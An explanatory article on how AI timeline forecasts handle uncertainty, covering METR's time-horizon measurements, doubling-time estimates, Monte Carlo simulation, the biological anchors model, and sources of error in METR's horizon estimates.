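# Uncertainty in AI timeline models: fixed parameters, growth rates and errors in both directions

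## How a timeline model turns assumptions into a date

An AI timeline model uses assumptions about AI progress to calculate a date, or a distribution of dates, for a milestone. The milestone is usually a level of ability, such as an AI system that can do all the programming work of the company that built it. Expert guesses about such milestones differ by decades. A model makes the assumptions behind a date explicit, so a reader who doubts one can change it and see how far the date moves, but it does not settle the disagreement.

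Even the simplest model needs three inputs: how capable AI systems are now, how fast they improve, and what level of ability counts as the milestone. Nobody knows any of the three exactly, and uncertainty about each makes the date more uncertain.

### The time horizon

Many recent timeline models use a measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates a system's success rate to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

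METR models the chance of success p on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting p = 0.8 into the equation gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, that is a quarter of the 50% figure. The gap can be wider: for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, the fitted curve gives about 12 hours at 50% and only a little over one hour at 80%. A threshold in hours therefore means little until the forecaster attaches a success rate to it. Someone who starts from the 80% horizon and keeps the same number of hours as the threshold adds more than three doublings to the distance.

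METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It covers mostly software work with a clear, automatically checkable result. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

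### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the time horizon now is h and doubles every τ months (τ, the Greek letter tau, is the doubling time). After t months the horizon is h × 2^(t/τ). The milestone arrives when this reaches the threshold H, and solving for the waiting time T gives

T = τ × log2(H/h)

The term log2(H/h) is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. The forecast date is the date of the starting measurement plus T.

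If h is 16 hours and H is 2,000 hours (one working year of 50 weeks at 40 hours), the ratio H/h is 125, just under 2^7 = 128, so the threshold is about 7 doublings away. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4 months for METR's earlier chart, which makes the wait about 28 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives 7 months as METR's older estimate, which makes the wait about 49 months. Counting from May 2026, the first wait ends in September 2028 and the second in June 2030.

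The 16 hours is the lower bound that METR gave in May 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the number is an illustration, not a firm estimate of where AI stood. The 2,000 hours is also an illustration. Forecasters have to choose H by judgement because no measurement establishes the horizon at which an AI system could, for example, replace a team of programmers.

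Doubling H or halving h adds one doubling, which delays the date by τ. A change in τ applies to every doubling, so one extra month of doubling time delays the milestone in this example by seven months.

METR has since published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which updates the measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from the news outlet The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If this is right and a work week is 40 hours, the 2,000-hour milestone in the example is now 5.6 doublings away. At 4 months per doubling, counted from November 2026, the milestone falls in October 2028, only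 a month later than before. The date barely moves because the horizon rose about as much in those six months as a 4-month doubling time implies. A new measurement changes the forecast only when it departs from the expected trend.

### Percentiles, averages and intervals

Most timeline models produce a distribution, which assigns probabilities across a range of possible dates, because a single date would not show the uncertainty in the inputs. These distributions usually have a right skew, or a long tail of late dates, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it could be.

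Consider an invented distribution of waiting times from May 2026, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Several numbers summarise it:

| Summary | Wait | Date | Chance that the milestone has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 18 months | November 2027 | 10% |
| Mode | 27 months | August 2028 | 29% |
| Median (50th percentile) | 36 months | May 2029 | 50% |
| Mean | 42 months | November 2029 | 61% |
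| 90th percentile | 72 months | May 2032 | 90% |

A percentile is the date by which the milestone has a given probability of arriving. The median is the 50th percentile, so arrival is equally likely before and after it. The mode is the date at which the probability distribution peaks. The mean is the average arrival date, and a few very late outcomes make it later. If the milestone never arrives in some share of cases, the mean has no finite value, but the median still exists as long as that share is below half.

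The mode causes the most confusion in public discussion. In this example the mode, or "most likely date", is August 2028, but there is a 71% chance that the milestone comes later.

The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, here from November 2027 to May 2032. It reaches 18 months to the early side of the median and 36 months to the late side. (The 80% has nothing to do with the 80% time horizon. One is a share of probability and the other a success rate on tasks.)

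Published forecasts can also fix the date and estimate the horizon that models will have reached by then. In January 2026 the longest horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending the trend to the end of the year. The doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40. The 80th percentile is 16 hours above the median and the 20th is only 9 below it, but the ratios are nearly equal, since 40 is about 1.7 times 24 and 24 is 1.6 times 15. Forecasts of quantities that grow by doubling often have intervals like this. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged her forecasts for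 software engineering much too conservative.

### Monte Carlo simulation

With one uncertain input, a forecaster can work out the distribution of dates by hand. With several, forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random. This method has four steps.

1. Give each uncertain input a distribution in place of a single value. The doubling time, for instance, might have a median of 5 months and an 80% interval from 3 to 8.
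2. Draw one value at random for every input.
3. Put the drawn values into the formula and record the date.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, sort the recorded dates and read off the percentiles. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000th earliest date is the 10th percentile.

Five made-up runs of the simple model look like this:

| Run | h (hours) | H (hours) | τ (months) | Doublings | Wait (months) |
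|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,000 | 4 | 8.4 | 34 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,000 | 7 | 6.0 | 42 |
| 3 | 24 | 2,000 | 3 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 4 | 20 | 8,000 | 8 | 8.6 | 69 |
| 5 | 16 | 2,000 | 4 | 7.0 | 28 |

The median wait is 34 months. The mean is higher, at 38, because run 4 combines a high threshold with slow growth. Five runs are far too few for a forecast, but more runs reduce only the noise from random drawing. If the distributions in step 1 are too narrow, or the formula in step 3 is wrong, the forecast will still be wrong after a million runs.

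An input that the forecaster leaves out of step 1 is a fixed parameter. It keeps the same value in every run, so the result does not reflect uncertainty about it.

### Three published models

The AI 2027 timelines model was published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, roughly an AI system that does the work of an AI company's best programmers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The model allows growth in the time horizon to accelerate before then.

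The same organisation's AI Futures Model followed in December 2025 and covers in more detail how AI systems speed up AI research. Its coding milestone is the automated coder, a system that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, so its dates are not directly comparable with those for the superhuman coder.

The third model, from February 2026, is Thomas Kwa's, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as one researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, and does not use the time horizon.

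Kwa's model still has the three kinds of input. The starting level is the share of AI research and development that AI systems could already automate in January 2026, which he puts between 25% and 50%. The growth comes from computing power and from the efficiency of AI software, which he assumes initially improves fivefold a year. The threshold is 99% automation. He draws the uncertain inputs from triangular distributions, which rise linearly to a peak and then fall linearly, and he plots 40 of the resulting trajectories. His median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the opening summary and mid-2032 in the list of findings. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, most of which he calls educated guesses.

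### Where the errors come from

Errors enter a forecast like this through the measurements, the parameter values, the form of the equations, and events outside the model.

Measurement error affects both the starting value h and the data behind the trend. The human task times are estimates, and ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the running example that is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a 4-month doubling time. The choice of tasks also affects h. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of task that AI can handle in real research. METR already cautions that its tasks are cleaner than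 most paid work, so part of this dispute is about which h to use. A forecaster whose milestone is the automation of real research has reason to start from a lower value.

The parameter values are also uncertain, above all the doubling time. Even with perfect measurements of past models, the rate over the next three years could differ from the rate over the last three. The estimated doubling time also depends on how past models are measured. METR (2026) reported that its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when it changed its set of tasks. Over seven doublings, that 20-day difference brings the date forward by between four and five months.

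The equations can be wrong even if every number in them is right. T = τ × log2(H/h) treats each doubling as equal to the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a related assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI depart from a straight line where the data required it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, which the formula counts as 3.3 doublings. Outside that flat stretch the relation was close to a straight line, which gives some support to extrapolating from 16 hours. But as of March 2026 METR's set contained no task longer than 30 hours, so those data could not be used to test whether the line continues to 2,000 hours.

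Events outside the model are the hardest to quantify. Kwa expects any reasonable timelines model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. He uses "wall" to mean something like growth in computing power and research staff slowing around 2030, with no new architecture and nothing else worth spending resources on. A simulation includes a deliberate slowdown only if its builder adds one, with a probability and a length. Otherwise, the 80% interval is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and a reader who thinks one is likely should shift probability towards later dates.

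## What is lost when the growth rate is held fixed

In the running example, a starting horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of 4 months gave a wait of about 28 months. METR's range for that starting horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours. With the doubling time fixed at 4 months, the two ends of this range give waits of about 32 and 21 months. If the doubling time can also lie anywhere between 89 days and 7 months, the wait could be as short as 15 months or as long as 55. Fixing the doubling time therefore reduces the spread in the forecast from 40 months to 11.

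### How an error in the growth rate builds up

If the horizon has a doubling time of τ and needs n doublings to reach the threshold, the wait is T = τ × n. An error in τ is therefore multiplied by n, which increases with the distance to the threshold. An error in the starting horizon, however, changes n by the same amount whether the threshold is a week of work or ten years of work.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if τ = 89 days | Wait if τ = 4 months | Wait if τ = 7 months |
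|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a work week) | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten work years) | 10.3 | 30 months | 41 months | 72 months |

The difference in wait between the fastest and slowest growth rates widens from 5 months in the first row to 42 in the last. Halving the starting horizon would add 4 months to every wait in the τ = 4 column.

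*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) made the same comparison when METR first published its time-horizon data. It started from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and set the threshold at 167 hours. That is eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the paper's doubling time of 218 days. If the doubling time were twice as long, the threshold would be reached another 4.8 years later, whereas if o1's horizon were half as long, the delay would be only 0.6 years.

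The error is even larger in forecasts that fix the date and estimate the horizon. Over one year, a doubling time of 89 days multiplies the horizon by 17 and a doubling time of 7 months multiplies it by 3.3, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of 5. After two years they differ by a factor of about 27. But after three months they differ by a factor of only 1.5, less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate. A model with the wrong growth rate can therefore agree with new measurements for months.

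### Combining the errors

Taking logarithms of T = τ × n turns the product into a sum:

log T = log τ + log n

The variance of a quantity measures how widely it spreads around its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. When two quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

Var(log T) = Var(log τ) + Var(log n)

For small errors, the standard deviation of a quantity's natural logarithm is roughly its percentage error. Independent errors of 30% in τ and 20% in n combine to √(0.30² + 0.20²), or 36%, rather than 50%, because they often partly cancel.

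Suppose that the running example's two ranges, 89 days to 7 months for τ and 8.5 to 55 hours for h, are both 80% intervals, and that log τ and log n both follow bell curves. The calculation then has four steps.

1. The upper end of the range for τ is 2.4 times the lower end, and the natural logarithm of 2.4 is 0.87. An 80% interval on a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so log τ has a standard deviation of 0.34 and a variance of 0.116.
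2. The range for h puts n between 5.2 and 7.9. By the same method, log n has a standard deviation of 0.16 and a variance of 0.027.
3. The variances add up to 0.143, which gives log T a standard deviation of 0.38.
4. The middle of the distribution is 4.5 months × 6.4 doublings, or 29 months. The 80% interval extends from it by a factor of 1.62 each way, from 18 to 47 months.

This interval is narrower than the 15 to 55 months at the start of the section because that range paired the fastest growth with the highest starting point and the slowest growth with the lowest, and independent errors that extreme rarely occur together.

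With τ fixed at 4.5 months, the 80% interval shrinks to 23–36 months. The middle of the forecast stays the same, but the chance that the milestone arrives within 20 months drops from 16% to 1%, as does the chance that it takes longer than 42 months. The narrower forecast would badly mislead someone who needs to prepare for an early or late arrival.

The growth rate matters most here partly because the example fixes the threshold at 2,000 hours. If the threshold had an 80% interval from 500 to 8,000 hours, n would contribute roughly three quarters as much variance as τ.

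The rule also requires τ and n to be independent. When they aren't, the sum needs another term, 2 × Cov(log τ, log n), where the covariance (Cov) is positive if the two tend to be high or low together. For example, when METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Higher horizons for recent models mean fewer doublings to the threshold, and the wider gap between old and new models means a shorter doubling time. Both changes bring the date forward, so a forecaster who treats τ and n as independent will make the interval too narrow.

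### Why an average growth rate misleads

A forecaster who has to choose one value for an uncertain growth rate can get the wrong answer by using the average, even when the average is correct.

Suppose that the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 months or 12 months. The average doubling time is 8 months. But the same uncertainty can be written as a growth rate of either 3 doublings a year or 1, and the average of those is 2 a year, or one every 6 months. The two averages lead to different forecasts:

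| | Wait for seven doublings | Growth after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| If τ is 4 months | 28 months | 64-fold |
| If τ is 12 months | 84 months | 4-fold |
| Average of the two outcomes | 56 months | 34-fold |
| Forecast from the average doubling time (8 months) | 56 months | 8-fold |
| Forecast from the average growth rate (2 doublings a year) | 42 months | 16-fold |

Using the average growth rate underestimates the wait by 14 months and gives less than half the correct growth. Using the average doubling time gives the correct average wait but underestimates the growth by a factor of four.

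The reason is Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards (convex functions). If f is such a curve and X is uncertain, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E means the average. The average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input, and the two are equal only if X has no spread or f is a straight line over its range. With a growth rate of g doublings a year, the wait in months is 12 × n/g and the growth after t years is 2^(g × t). Both curves bend upwards in g, so putting the average g into either one gives too small a number. The wait is a straight line in τ, however, so the average doubling time gives the average wait exactly.

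Medians behave differently because they depend only on the order of the outcomes. Suppose the doubling time τ is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 12 months. The waits are then 28, 42 and 84 months, and the median wait of 42 months comes from the median doubling time of 6 months. Growth after 24 months is 64-fold, 16-fold or 4-fold, and the median again comes from the 6-month case. As long as the output always rises or always falls with the input, the median input gives the median output. With several uncertain inputs this is only approximately true. Fixing each input at its median still usually gives a date near the middle of the distribution, but it leaves out the spread.

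### How far estimates of the growth rate disagree

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. The result depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks | Wait from 16 to 2,000 hours, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
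| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 45 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold | 30 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 20 months |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the 2019 fit uses their old scores in both columns. For the fit since 2023, METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days on the new tasks, which excludes both 89 and 196 days. An error bar around any one of these fits therefore doesn't include the uncertainty about which period best predicts the future.

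A long period includes more models and depends less on any one of them, while a short period is closer to current conditions. The original 2024–2025 trend, however, used only six models. The choice also depends on why growth sped up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If that is right, the 89-day rate is temporary. The later estimates of 3.6 and 4 months are slower than the 89-day rate but much faster than the 196-day trend.

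The estimated growth rate also depends on the test. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are too low for the easiest tasks, which would make older models look weaker and growth look faster.

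Some timeline models use computing power and algorithmic progress in place of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. A thousandfold gain takes 6.3 years at 3-fold a year and 1.7 years at 60-fold.

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) includes an estimate of 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold growth a year, from a study of language models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The fivefold growth assumed in Thomas Kwa's simple model is also towards the low end. Estimates differ partly because they are based on different tasks. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on an AI forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the apparent speed of progress differs by an order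 of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Forecasters therefore have to decide which kind of task their milestone resembles before using any of these numbers.

### Carrying the uncertainty into a date

Kwa and colleagues let the growth rate vary when they extrapolated METR's first results. They estimated when AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours and tested how far errors in their data could move that date. For each source of error, they made 10,000 altered copies of the data and found the date each copy implied.

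The alterations covered five sources of error. The researchers bootstrapped the tasks, runs and models, drawing new samples at random from the existing ones so that some items appeared more than once and others not at all. This shows how much the result depends on the particular items in the sample. They also tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the curves, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the variation in human completion times. They then combined all five sources of error.

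Altering the data and refitting the trend produces a slope and a current level from each copy of the data, so the date reflects any correlation between them, which drawing τ and h separately would miss. This matters because errors in METR's horizons are highly correlated between models. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

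The March 2025 version of the paper gave a central estimate of late 2029 and an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited sample of tasks and runs. A revised version that includes OpenAI's later model o3 gave a central estimate of mid-2029 and an interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The interval is only about two years wide, which is narrow for a forecast that far ahead, because the method covers uncertainty about the past growth rate but assumes that the same rate will continue. Kwa and colleagues said that most of their uncertainty was about future changes to the trend and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work. They thought that training models to carry out long sequences of actions might have raised the growth rate since 2024, either permanently or as a one-off gain. Limits on computing power could slow growth, and automating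 AI research could speed it up.

The March version also extrapolates from the 2024–2025 trend alone, which puts half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, roughly two years before the main estimate. Changing the period used to fit the trend therefore moved the date by about the full width of the 80% interval. Progress since then has been closer to the faster 2024–2025 trend. If the horizon doubles every 4 months from 16 hours in May 2026, it reaches 167 hours in mid-2027, before either version's main interval begins.

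### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast with fixed growth rates is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimated when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and it was the standard model of AI timelines for several years.

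The model has two halves. The first estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used six hypotheses, each of which compares the training with something in biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation in all of evolution. For the three hypotheses based on neural networks, she used the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

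F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is roughly the time a person takes to think for one second. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time each useful piece of training feedback takes. It is unrelated to the threshold H in the formula for T and to METR's time horizon. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and K and α set how much training data a network of that size needs.

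This half of the model contains much uncertainty. Cotra gave probability distributions to F, P, K and α. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and split it into short, medium and long ranges. The median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H. She then combined the hypotheses into one distribution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she gave the six hypotheses 90% of the probability and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

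The second half estimates how fast the available computation grows, using single values as inputs. It assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 years from 2025, up to set limits. It also assumes that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, because Cotra expected less room for improvement where the requirement was already low. Each hypothesis still has only one growth path. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive forecast alongside her best guess. These show the effect of different assumptions, but they do not widen the main distribution.

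According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, that distribution gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux", and she wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

In February 2022, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the report used point estimates for prices, algorithms and spending, so its final distribution left out the uncertainty about all three. The comment also called the hardware forecast too optimistic, which would make the dates too early. Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection to point estimates in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He shortened the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, lowered the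 estimate of the computation a transformative model would need to run, and reweighted the hypotheses. These changes moved the median from about 2052 to about 2036. He kept the halving times as single values, though he thought they should be distributions that change over time, and tried to allow for the missing uncertainty afterwards in a separate personal estimate.

Other people's growth rates moved the result in the opposite direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 forecasters predicted several of the trends that Cotra had used. Hadshar and the institute put the answers from superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, into Cotra's model. The model then gave a 35% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2070, whereas her own inputs gave about 46% by 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors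 inputs* attributes most of the difference to the rates at which prices fall and spending grows. The analysis also combined the most aggressive forecasts for all the trends, then the most conservative, and treated the two results as a 90% interval. That would be correct only if the errors always moved together. If they were independent, the interval would be too wide, for the same reason that 15 to 55 months was too wide in the running example.

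Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI on AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs with data from Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that effective computation, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which had been about 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gave 2030.

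Astral Codex Ten puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. That takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the amount of computation required would change the date by less than two years at the slower rate. Cotra's uncertainty about the requirement still mattered because it covered many factors of ten, but she modelled it and left out the uncertainty about growth.

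Astral Codex Ten suggests that distributions for the growth rates might have shown how important algorithmic progress was and given more probability to early dates. They would have helped, but probably not enough, because the studies Cotra relied on gave halving times between 13 and 36 months, while progress of 3-fold a year means halving every 7.6 months. Even at the fast end of the published range, effective computation would have grown only about 5-fold a year, and the same distance would have taken 17 years. Her distribution would have had to extend well beyond the estimates available in 2020 to include what actually happened.

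## Errors in the measurements behind the trend

The doubling times in the last section come from lines drawn through METR's time horizons, which are themselves estimates. METR publishes an error bar with each estimate, but the error bars leave out several possible errors. These errors can move a forecast by a month or by more than a year, depending largely on whether they affect all AI models alike or mainly the latest ones.

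### How METR estimates a horizon

As of early 2026, METR's task set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI model typically attempts every task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. Where no such times exist, a researcher estimates the length.

For each AI model separately, METR then looks for the values of h and β in the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) that make the observed results most likely. These are the values that maximise

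Σ w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of attempts that succeeded, p is the success rate that the curve predicts, and the weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which limits the influence of any one type of work.

The logarithms heavily penalize confident wrong predictions. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on an easy task and the AI model manages 90%. This lowers the sum about 18 times as much as a prediction of 40% on a hard task where the model manages 50%, although both predictions miss by about ten percentage points. A few failures on tasks that take people a minute can therefore change the estimate for tasks that take them ten hours.

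### What the confidence intervals cover

METR builds its 95% confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the data at three levels:

1. Draw a new sample of task families, with repeats allowed.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way, and within each task, draw attempts.
3. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

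The result estimates how much the horizon could have differed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. This is sampling error, and more tasks reduce it. When METR raised the number of tasks longer than 8 hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, which is still wide. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave the earlier estimate for the same AI model as 4 hours 49 minutes, and one of the method's main authors wrote there that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

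The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours that extends much further above the estimate than below it. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where its ability ends. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

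Resampling cannot reveal a bias, because every resampled copy of the data uses the same task lengths, type of curve and definition of success. If the long tasks' lengths are overestimated, they are overestimated in every copy, and the whole interval is too high. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### METR's checks of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake of this sort. Its fitting procedure had included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For an AI model that passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For a weak AI model, which fails most tasks, the estimate was too short. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR's doubling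 times of 89 and 131 days date from January, before the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

A note of 20 March then examined other choices in the analysis. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to them because it had the longest horizon at the time.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail these. Because the fit penalizes such failures heavily, the curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

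METR also tried about ten other methods. Some used curves with thicker tails or a 99.5% ceiling on the success rate, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular formula. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and measured how well each method predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same β for every AI model predicted these results best. METR's figures imply that this method gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published value. Because the method predicted best, its lower estimate is some evidence that the published value is too high.

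The 80% horizon is even less certain because the whole curve has only two parameters, so results on hard tasks can change the estimate for easy ones. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter, and an overly shallow curve would explain at least part of the increase. A Bayesian reanalysis of the same data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

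**Public and private tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI company could in principle train on them. Removing them changes most 50% horizons by 5–10%, in either direction, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed.

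Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. RE-Bench rewards repeated optimisation, which this AI model is good at elsewhere too. METR therefore considers the high scores legitimate and treats the drop as an example of how much a handful of tasks can matter. METR has no strict rule for selecting tasks and does not pick them at random from a well-defined population, so its choice of tasks is not an ordinary source of sampling error. When it changed the set in January, it thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

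The task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. As a result, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, and an AI model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done.

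Capping every task at 8 hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which has three steps:

1. Add further random noise to the task lengths, in several amounts, and fit the curve to 200 altered datasets for each amount.
2. Find how the horizon changes as the noise increases.
3. Extend this relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all.

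For Claude Opus 4.6, the result is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. The noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. Overall, METR estimates that it inflates the 50% horizons of the leading AI models enough to justify reducing them by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The last step extrapolates beyond the data. When METR doubled the existing noise, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon.

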